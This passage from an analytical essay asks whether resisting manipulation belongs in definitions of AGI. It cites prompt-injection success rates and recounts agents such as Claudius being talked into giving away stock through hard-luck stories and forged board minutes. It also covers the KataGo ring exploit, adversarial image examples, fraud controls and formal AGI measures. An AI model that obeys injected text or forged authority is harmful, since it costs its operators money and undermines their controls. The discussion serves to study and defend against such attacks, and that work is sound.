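OpenAI has reported progress too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one type of attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35. Indirect attacks, which come through text from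 third parties, are still the weak point, and an agent that can't read such text can do very little office work.

In June 2026, an AI assistant open to public attack withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection works, but still advised against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated one might succeed.

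### Work for a cooperative client

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can complete paid freelance work. It contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

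When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, achieved partly through better software around the model. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had improved in coding, reasoning and vision, so the July score probably understates what the newest agents can do.

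In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) lists the kinds of work involved, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The clients want their projects to succeed, and nobody gains if the agent does them badly. The index also leaves out the parts of a freelancer's life that involve an opponent, such as haggling over the fee or spotting a client who won't pay. Claudius's weakness for hard-luck stories would not have lowered its score on the index.

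Agents have improved quickly over the past year, both at cooperative work and at resisting prompt injection. But a high score on the index is not evidence that an agent can protect its employer's money from someone trying to take it.

### Jobs that include an opponent

Claims handlers receive false claims, and purchasing staff receive inflated invoices. Moderators deal with spammers who rewrite their posts to get past the rules. A lawyer's opponent is often another lawyer, who is paid to find weaknesses in their case. Sales staff, like Claudius, bargain with customers who want the goods for free.

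Job statistics don't usually record whether anybody gains from deceiving the worker, so the share of work that involves an opponent is a matter of judgement. It also depends on whether we count jobs or hours. A large share of jobs probably involve an opponent now and then, since even teachers mark copied essays and recruiters read embellished CVs. The share of hours is much smaller, because most claims and most customers are honest. But hours are a poor guide to how much resisting deception matters, because a claims handler who paid every false claim would soon attract many more, even if they processed every honest claim perfectly.

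*Metis AI* treats this as a property of certain tasks that no improvement in models will remove. The paper uses the term "adversarial co-evolution" to mean that intelligent opponents keep adapting to exploit the AI's behaviour, and each solution changes the problem. One reason it gives is economic, since a defender has to protect every point, while an attacker needs only one and can move on as soon as somebody repairs it. Another, from research on fraud and spam detection, is that ordinary classifiers are designed on the assumption that future data won't depend on the classifier, but fraudsters change their behaviour in response to whichever one a company uses. The paper recommends that people lead such work and AI support them.

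This explains well why the work is never finished, but it is a weaker argument that AI can't do it. The paper's example of pure co-evolution is a hobbyist forum where spammers get round every detection method within weeks. Yet its opening example of a task that AI "handles natively" is sorting spam from other email. Spam filters work well enough because their operators keep retraining them. Human moderators face the same spammers, so the arms race alone gives people no advantage over machines.

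A more modest argument withstands these objections. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, and many of those tasks involve someone who wants the worker to fail, then resisting manipulation is part of doing them. An agent that finds suppliers quickly and writes charming messages, but can be talked into giving away the stock, has not matched a human shopkeeper. The definition of AGI doesn't need a separate robustness clause, because the tasks as people actually do them already include this requirement.

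The standard would require an agent to withstand about as much as a competent human worker does, not every attack that anyone could devise, and it would require no resistance for tasks with no opponent. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar distinction in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), which proposes measuring how often agents misinterpret a cooperative user. They leave prompt injection out of that measure because it involves someone tricking the agent. Under their division, turning down $100 for the Irn-Bru and accepting the forged minutes would be failures on separate tests, though a shopkeeper needs to pass both.

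### Rules, approvals and audits

People fall for fraud too, so employers don't rely on their staff to see through every trick. A cashier can't authorise a large refund alone, many firms have one person order goods and another pay for them, and auditors check the books afterwards. On this view, it is unfair to test an agent alone and then call it incapable, since a firm can put the same controls around it.

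Project Vend supports this reply. Anthropic counted mandatory procedures among its most effective changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

A simple calculation shows how much a limit can achieve. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims and saves $4 on each compared with a human handler, or $40,000 in all. If a successful fraud costs $20,000, two of them wipe out the saving. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the figure for Opus 5 in the table above, that would take about 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that a person has to approve every payment above $500 and catches the large frauds. It would then take 80 successful frauds, and about 40,000 attempts, to do the same damage. (The approver's wages would come out of the saving.)

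The newsroom trial shows that limits fixed in code are likely to hold better than an approver that can be persuaded. Long persuaded Cash, the approver, but a checkout programmed to reject any price below cost would have kept the goods from going free, however official the minutes looked. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting such limits in the ordinary code that surrounds the model and decides which tools an agent can use. This rule would also have blocked a sensible clearance sale, so a person or program has to decide on exceptions, and that decision-maker becomes the new target for deception.

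Controls designed for people may also work poorly for agents. A month-end audit limits the damage from one gullible clerk, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands of copies before the next audit. On the other hand, a fix can reach every copy overnight, much faster than staff can be retrained.

The reply is right that agents and people should be compared under the same controls. An agent that lost no more to fraud than a human clerk, with the same spending limits and audits, would have matched the clerk at guarding against fraud, even if a determined attacker could still fool it. If it needed a person to check every sale to reach that level, the person would still be doing that part of the job.

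## What a successful trick shows about a mind

An agent that gives away stock whenever a customer forges a memo does a shopkeeper's job badly. Critics of AI often go further and conclude that the agent never understood shopkeeping. Teachers reason similarly about a pupil who knows that seven eights are fifty-six but can't say what eight sevens are. The pupil has probably memorised a line of the times table, so the failure casts doubt on how they got the other answers right.

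The inference is only as strong as the assumption that a mind with real understanding wouldn't make the same mistake. Let $U$ mean that a system understands its subject, and $E$ that somebody has found a certain kind of trick that beats it. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the system lacks understanding:

$$\frac{P(\text{not }U \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{not }U)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{not }U)}{P(E \mid U)}$$

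Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack understanding, and searchers find such a trick against 90% of systems that lack it. If they find one against only 3% of systems that have it, a successful trick raises the odds that the system lacks understanding to 30 to 1. If they find one against 60%, the odds rise only to 3 to 2.

These figures are invented, but they show why the effort needed to find a trick matters. A long enough search will probably find a trick against either kind of system, so finding one after such a search is weak evidence about which kind it is. KataGo's weakness is harder to interpret. It took a lot of computing to find, but a novice who has heard the danger explained can avoid it, which suggests that KataGo lacks something basic.

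### Potemkin villages and overattribution

The best-known version of the inference comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which studied image classifiers that confidently mislabelled images after an attacker had altered them too slightly for people to notice. Goodfellow and his colleagues wrote that such classifiers were not learning "the true underlying concepts" and had instead built "a Potemkin village", or false front. The classifiers did well on natural images but failed on images that hardly ever occur in nature.

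The paper's explanation is less damning than its metaphor. A simple classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ numbers by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$, the total rises by about 10.5, although no single number has changed visibly.

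The simplest classifiers can also be fooled by deliberately altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "somewhat misguided" to criticize deep networks for this flaw, because deep networks can at least represent functions that resist the attack. Training one network on altered images cut its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) accused researchers of overattribution, a term from animal psychology for crediting a creature with a concept because its behaviour looks like ours. DeepMind had trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. According to a popular video, after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. Researchers at the company Vicarious then made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height, and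 a more advanced system than DeepMind's failed. Marcus concluded that the network had no concept of a wall or a tunnel and had only learned responses that suited the exact game it had trained on.

The Breakout network failed because conditions were unfamiliar, not because an adversary was trying to beat it. Marcus's evidence on language, which came from Jia and Liang, was closer to an attack. They had added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.

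Both criticisms are now out of date. They concerned networks that could only label images, play a video game or pick out words in a passage, whereas a current chat model can explain what a tunnel is and write its own version of Breakout. A milder form of the problem with misleading sentences lasted longer. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test by Apple researchers that added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem mentions that five of the kiwis a boy picked are smaller than average, which doesn't change how many he has. Several models did much worse with such details than without them. Those models are now old, so their mistakes aren't good evidence about the newest ones.

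According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), findings like these led many researchers to regard the networks' intelligence as "alien" and "brittle". These are different faults. A system that solved every problem by methods no person would recognise would be alien but not brittle. Most replies to the Potemkin argument defend alien intelligence and work less well as a defence of brittle intelligence.

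### Patterns that people cannot see

One reply is that a classifier fooled by an altered image may be responding to something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

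$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. If some useful features are too faint for people to see, the classifier will learn them, and an attacker can reverse them without anyone noticing.

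To test whether such features exist, the team altered photographs just enough to make a standard classifier mislabel them, for example by calling a dog a cat, and then kept the classifier's labels. They did this throughout a training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version, they chose the false labels at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so a classifier that learned from the features people see would get the test photographs wrong.

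| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score about 10%. The new classifier did far better, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends partly on human judgement, since people decided which changes to an image shouldn't affect its label.

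They acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who built examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their account more directly, reporting that the features are of little use to networks trained by other methods. The original experiment still rules out the simplest Potemkin story, in which the classifier has learned nothing real beyond what people can see.

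The reply helps explain KataGo's weakness but is less successful at excusing it. If David Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, its method is much like a feature that is useful but not robust. People can argue about whether an altered photograph of a dog should still be labeled a dog, because people supply the labels. But the rules of Go determine whether a ring of stones is captured, so KataGo was wrong by the standard of the game it had trained to win.

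### Knowing something and showing it

Another reply, from psychology, is *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has made a slip.

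Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds try to remove obstacles that might hide a competence. Babies who drop their toys may understand something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

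Firestone considered it confirmed that people and machines differ in judging whether two shapes are the same. People find the task trivial, but nine image networks did little better than chance, and the researchers who tested them blamed a basic limit of networks in which information flows only forward. The next year, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that feedback connections might not be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks. So even a careful conclusion that machines lack some competence may later need revising.

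By this distinction, KataGo's early passing looks like a failure of performance, since it was far ahead on the board. The ring looks more like a missing competence, because limited search time is the most obvious obstacle to KataGo using a skill it has, and removing that obstacle didn't fix the problem. Jailbreaks may be failures of performance, since the models that answered disguised requests could nearly always recognise the same requests as harmful when asked plainly.

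### Strange intelligence and optical illusions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that AI is alien but deny that this counts against it. They call human-style thinking "familiar intelligence" and contrast it with "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately and fly well in different conditions. Similarly, if a network reaches the same answers as people by a different method, we should expect it to fail in different cases.

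They argue that critics who dismiss a system over one absurd mistake implicitly rank all minds on a single scale. On such a scale, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put a classifier far below any human. If intelligence is a very large collection of separate abilities, the mistake shows only that the classifier has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

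This is a good argument against inferring stupidity from a single error. The comparison with illusions is less convincing, because an illusion rarely makes a person fail the whole task. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People still see the difference after they learn about the illusion, but a carpenter can cut a shelf to the right length anyway by using a tape measure. KataGo's nearest equivalent to a tape measure is a longer search, and it usually still lost when it searched longer.

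Some illusions are much more dangerous. Pilots flying through cloud can lose their sense of which way is up, and some have crashed as a result. Flight schools therefore teach pilots to trust their instruments over their senses. Trained pilots still feel the false sensation, but they can fly the plane despite it.

Exploits also matter under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. If generality means succeeding in many environments, a blind spot that seldom comes up reduces it very little, but if an opponent can trigger the blind spot at will, the system fails in every environment that contains such an opponent.

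### People as targets

The Potemkin argument assumes that images which fool machines leave people unaffected. This difference arises partly because machines receive more detail. A classifier receives the exact pixel values from a file, while a person sees the image on a screen that may not display the smallest changes, and the eye blurs them further.

Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) that removed some of this advantage. They put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that would still fool the networks. The altered image of a cat then had features that also looked dog-like to people. When they showed such images only briefly, people tended to call the cat a dog.

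Zhou and Firestone tested people under a machine's constraints. Some networks confidently label patterns of meaningless noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person asked to describe one of these patterns might mention grey bars and swirls, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose between "crossword puzzle" and alternatives such as "bagel" or "starfish", they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

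The experiments show that some of the apparent gap between people and machines came from the test conditions. They don't show that people are as easy to fool as classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues needed larger, more visible changes and brief viewing, and Zhou and Firestone's subjects weren't claiming to see an actual crossword.

Fraud is closer to what happened to the shopkeeping agent Claudius. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of this fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. People don't conclude from this that the employees didn't understand invoices. But the FBI's figures don't include failed attempts, so they can't be used to compare how often employees and agents are fooled.

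People also seem to be less resistant to persuasion than their experience with other people would suggest, much as poker programs looked nearly unbeatable until researchers built an opponent to exploit them. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity after a good argument isn't a mistake, so this result is not evidence of gullibility in the way that falling for fraud is.

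### What a fair comparison needs

Nobody has attacked a person the way researchers attacked KataGo. They could copy it, reset it after every game, run it on any position and play it millions of times. An attacker can't reset a cashier to the moment before the first suspicious phone call. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired.

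These differences can make one of two equally gullible minds seem much easier to fool. Suppose a fraudster's story has a 5% chance of fooling a cashier each time they hear it, and the same chance of fooling an agent. If the cashier stops taking the fraudster's calls after two, the fraudster has a 9.8% chance of success. If the agent doesn't remember earlier attempts and the fraudster tries 100 times, the chance is 99.4%.

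Claims about how people would handle the same trick also need real data. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A critic who says that no person would fall for forged board minutes, without having tried them on anybody, may be doing this. Comparisons can also be biased in the model's favour. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that exams designed for people assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet, so a model's high score may exaggerate its ability.

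It is less obvious whether people and machines should face the same tricks. One series of experiments used small patches of photographs, selected through tests on people. People could recognise the object in a patch until the patch shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. The accuracy of image networks declined gradually, and researchers concluded that people and networks see in basically different ways. But when another team used patches selected through tests on a network, the networks showed the same sudden collapse.

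A fair test of gullibility should give attackers the same budget to develop tricks for each kind of target, because a script that frightens a pensioner may do nothing to a language model. Researchers can't reset a person, but they can try a trick once on each of 1,000 people, then once on each of 1,000 fresh copies of the agent. Fraudsters already develop their scripts this way, trying them on many people and keeping the ones that work. To measure learning, the researchers would need to try the trick again on the same people, and on agents that remembered the first attempt.

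### Being fooled again

The two measurements could easily rank the same agents differently. An agent might fall for a trick 90% of the time at first, but become half as likely to fall for it after each attempt. However long the attacker continues, that agent will be fooled an average of at most 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 times. A frozen agent that falls for the trick 1% of the time will be fooled about 10 times in 1,000 attempts. The frozen agent is much harder to fool at first, but after 180 attempts it will, on average, have been fooled more often than the agent that learns.

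For most work, then, failing to learn is a more serious deficit than being fooled once. It is also better evidence about intelligence, since any mind can meet a trick it hasn't seen before. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, drawing on François Chollet, include adaptability in their definition and say that success needn't come on the first try. On that account, a player can lose once to the ring trick and still be highly skilled at Go, but losing to it game after game is harder to excuse. The exception is work in which a single failure is a disaster, because a low chance of being fooled the first time then matters more than any ability to learn.

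In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. Someone with the syndrome might fall for the same trick every morning, but Duffy doesn't think such deficits mean that a person lacks general intelligence. This seems right, and it is a reason not to make memory part of the definition of intelligence. But an employer would still hesitate to put that person in charge of a till, and people's ability to hold jobs is part of what an AGI would have to match.

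What a system learns from a loss matters as much as whether it learns. KataGo's extra training protected it from attackers it had already met but not from new kinds of ring, whereas a person can learn the general danger from one explanation. People can also explain a trick in words to a language model, which they can't do with KataGo, so testers could explain one version of a fraud to an agent and then try ten others. Claudius did badly at the much easier task of keeping to its own decision to stop offering discount codes.

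Many exploits would soon stop working on systems that learn in use, and their test results would go out of date sooner. But an opponent could also try to teach them false lessons. A fraudster might place a dozen small, honest orders to earn an agent's trust before placing a large dishonest one, as con artists do with people. An agent that drew too broad a lesson from a single fraud might start turning away honest customers. Learning is therefore an improvement only if the system can also judge which experiences to learn from.

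### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that people infer understanding in one another from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that the same kind of evidence should count for machines.

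Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that the four academics set out three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: basic conversation, expert work such as doctoral-level problem-solving, and revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. They concluded in February 2026 that the best models had passed the first two. They say perfection isn't required because no individual human is perfect.

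They apply the same reasoning to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. They write that hallucinations are becoming rarer and that, in any case, humans "are prone to false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions". By their reasoning, such errors shouldn't disqualify machines from being generally intelligent, since they don't disqualify people.

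Philosophers on Daily Nous objected to this reply. Elisa Freschi argued that the word "hallucination" is misleading because a model picks the wrong statistical association, so its mistakes are quite unlike a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this and answer that unfamiliar mistakes aren't necessarily worse. Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. A philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out, and researchers could check this against the professor's actual errors, but a language model's errors are unpredictable.

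That objection has some experimental support. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgment when the evidence was thin, while models gave confident answers. Misplaced confidence also makes an exploit more damaging. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed high until just before it lost the ring, so it had no sign that it should search for longer.

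Other critics reject the method itself. Tim Maudlin pointed out on Daily Nous that an enormous look-up table could in principle answer any typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects that Chen and colleagues assume functionalism, the view that intelligence is a matter of what a system does. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we don't need intelligence to explain language models' output, because we already know they produce it by predicting the next word or part of a word. But a complete account of the brain would also explain human behaviour in terms of cells and signals, and nobody would conclude that humans lack intelligence.

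*Turing cycles* (2026) doubts that the question has a single answer, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities and machines have only some of them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus name one that they consider essential to AGI and still missing, "resistance to systematic failure". Chen and colleagues' reply on hallucination compares how often, on average, people and machines go wrong in ordinary use. That comparison doesn't address systematic failure, because someone with an exploit can decide when the system will go wrong.

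Their standard applies only partly to exploits. A system can be fooled and still meet it, since intelligent people lose money to fraud every day. But under this standard machines must also meet the same requirements as people, and a competent adult who had lost to the ring trick several times and then heard it explained would stop losing to it. A frozen program that keeps losing falls below that standard at Go.

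Falling short at Go alone wouldn't refute a claim about "almost all" cognitive tasks, but a trick that worked across many kinds of work would be stronger evidence against it. An agent that never learned to doubt forged documents would do worse than people at purchasing, payroll and insurance claims, however good it was at mathematics.

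## How formal definitions treat the adversary

Defining AGI as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks leaves open whether those tasks include an opponent, and how hard the opponent may try. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. One such condition is whether anybody is trying to make the system fail, which the best-known definitions of AGI don't specify.

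### Definitions in common use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't mention opponents, but plenty of valuable work has them, including purchasing, insurance and law. If outperforming a person means earning more for the employer, then money lost to fraud counts against the system. But because the definition only requires outperforming humans at "most" work, a system could fail at every job that involves bargaining or guarding against fraud and still qualify, provided such jobs make up less than half of the total.

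In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper also grades specialised programs and rates AlphaZero as superhuman.

A percentile only has meaning for a stated task. KataGo is better than any human at beating professionals who play normally. If the task is instead to beat an amateur who knows the ring trick, the world champion would almost always win and KataGo would usually lose, so KataGo would rank below many ordinary club players. Both are Go tasks, and the levels don't specify which to use.

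*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more specific definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, it divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

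None of the ten abilities requires resistance to an opponent, although a few of the tests come close. Many exam results count only "subject to memorization and robustness checks", in which testers rephrase the questions. These checks are there to catch companies that trained their models on the test, and don't show whether a system can resist a stranger's attack. For full marks in vision and hearing, a system must recognise distorted images and transcribe noisy recordings, but nobody picks the distortion or noise to exploit its weaknesses. One test of reasoning, worth 1%, changes the rule for sorting cards without warning.

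The nearest thing to a trick is a set of questions with false premises, such as one about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign he never fought. A system that invents an answer has let the questioner mislead it. But the testers write these questions in advance and don't try a new approach when the first one fails.

The omission is probably deliberate. One co-author, Christian Szegedy, also helped write the paper that compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, and another, Andy Zou, is affiliated with Gray Swan, which ran the competitions to hijack AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues also list kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One is "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, so they evidently regard the ability to survive attack as a separate milestone.

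*A Definition of AGI* rules out one weakness that matters a great deal against opponents, the inability to retain what they reveal. A system gets the 10% for long-term memory only if it can recall and apply new information in a later session, often after 48 hours of other experience. GPT-5 scored zero on this component. A frozen program that forgets each fraud attempt by the next day can't reach 100%, however well it does on everything else.

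Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that adding up scores can hide a crippling gap, since a system with no long-term memory could still get 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the scores with a varying exponent. Writing $x_i$ for the score on ability $i$, the general formula for such an average is

$$M_p = \Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

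With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, the weakest abilities count for more. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth gets 91% with $p = 1$, about 79% as $p$ approaches 0, and 53% with $p = -1$. As $p$ becomes very negative, the result approaches 10%, the lowest of the ten scores. Lowering $p$ therefore shifts the result smoothly from average-case to worst-case performance, but only across the tested abilities. If resistance to deception isn't one of them, the result won't reflect a system's inability to resist it, whatever the value of $p$.

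### Two opponents under Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks by including every task. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A Go opponent and a customer with forged minutes are both part of an environment in this sense.

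Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ be the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The formula gives simpler ones more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the behaviour of environment $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An agent with limited experience has to guess what kind of world it is in, and Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation.

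Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent will sometimes lose. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, asks about each in turn, and hands it over whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is plainly the intelligent answer, but the questioner will shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what you know, so this death doesn't count against the victim's intelligence.

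KataGo's losses are harder to excuse this way, because the ring was visible on the board and the same bot lost to Pelrine 14 times. How much the formula penalises such losses depends on the length of the program needed to describe the opponent.

KataGo could lose every game to an opponent built only to beat it, and its score would hardly change. The opponent's program contains a complete copy of KataGo, which it uses to look for moves that KataGo will answer badly. If the copy takes up 10 megabytes and can't be compressed further, the program is at least 80 million bits long, and the opponent's weight in the score is below $2^{-80{,}000{,}000}$.

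Now consider a general learner. Its program contains the rules of Go, a learning method and an instruction to keep adjusting its play until it beats whoever it is facing. It doesn't mention KataGo, so it might fit into 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. It finds the ring trick by playing, much as Wang and colleagues' program did (with the extra help of being able to query KataGo's network). Its weight of $2^{-80{,}000}$ is also tiny, but so is the weight of any environment that includes Go. A strong conventional opponent also needs the rules and a learning method, so its program should be of roughly similar length. The formula therefore has no built-in preference for opponents who play normally over opponents who hunt for flaws. (Only very roughly, since ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold.)

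The formula also penalizes agents that don't learn. In a match of a million games, each worth a millionth of the total reward, an opponent might lose the first 200,000, then discover the trick and win 97% of the rest. A frozen KataGo would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224. A player who worked out a defence after 1,000 losses and went back to winning would score 0.999.

The contrast between the two opponents is weaker than it looks, because $K$ measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. The shortest description of KataGo might be the training code plus the random numbers used in training, which could recreate the network, rather than a copy of the network itself. If the training were easy to reproduce exactly, the opponent built around KataGo would also have a fairly short program and get much more weight. How much an exploit lowers a program's intelligence would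 then depend partly on how carefully its developers recorded their training runs, which seems irrelevant. The lengths also depend on which computer language the formula uses, and a language with KataGo built in would make the specialised opponent's program very short.

A single game as complicated as Go has little effect on the total. Opponents that learn matter more in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a program needs very little code to count your past choices and play whatever beats the most common one. An agent with predictable habits loses reward in all such games, so the formula penalises exploitable agents. Nobody can say how large the penalty is, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment.

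### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Practical evaluations replace this infinite sum with an average over a chosen distribution of tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality this way but argues that the average isn't enough. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so their results would diverge if the mix of tasks changed. The paper therefore also tracks how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty.

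This seems to fit KataGo's case, since it makes mistakes in positions that a warned novice can handle. But success at each level is still an average over all tasks of that difficulty. Ring positions are so rare in normal play that they would hardly lower KataGo's success rate on easy positions, at least until an opponent began to create them on purpose.

Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "this system is an AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. An agent $A$ can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, a distribution $\mu$ over them, a scoring method $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ that limits the agent's computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The agent must then meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, robustness and an accurate sense of its own chances of success.

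Majumdar defines two overall scores. One is the average:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\,[\,\Pi(\tau,A;B)\,]$$

The other is a tail score, the level that the agent reaches on all but a fraction $\delta$ of tasks:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\{\theta : \mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}(\Pi(\tau,A;B) \ge \theta) \ge 1-\delta\}$$

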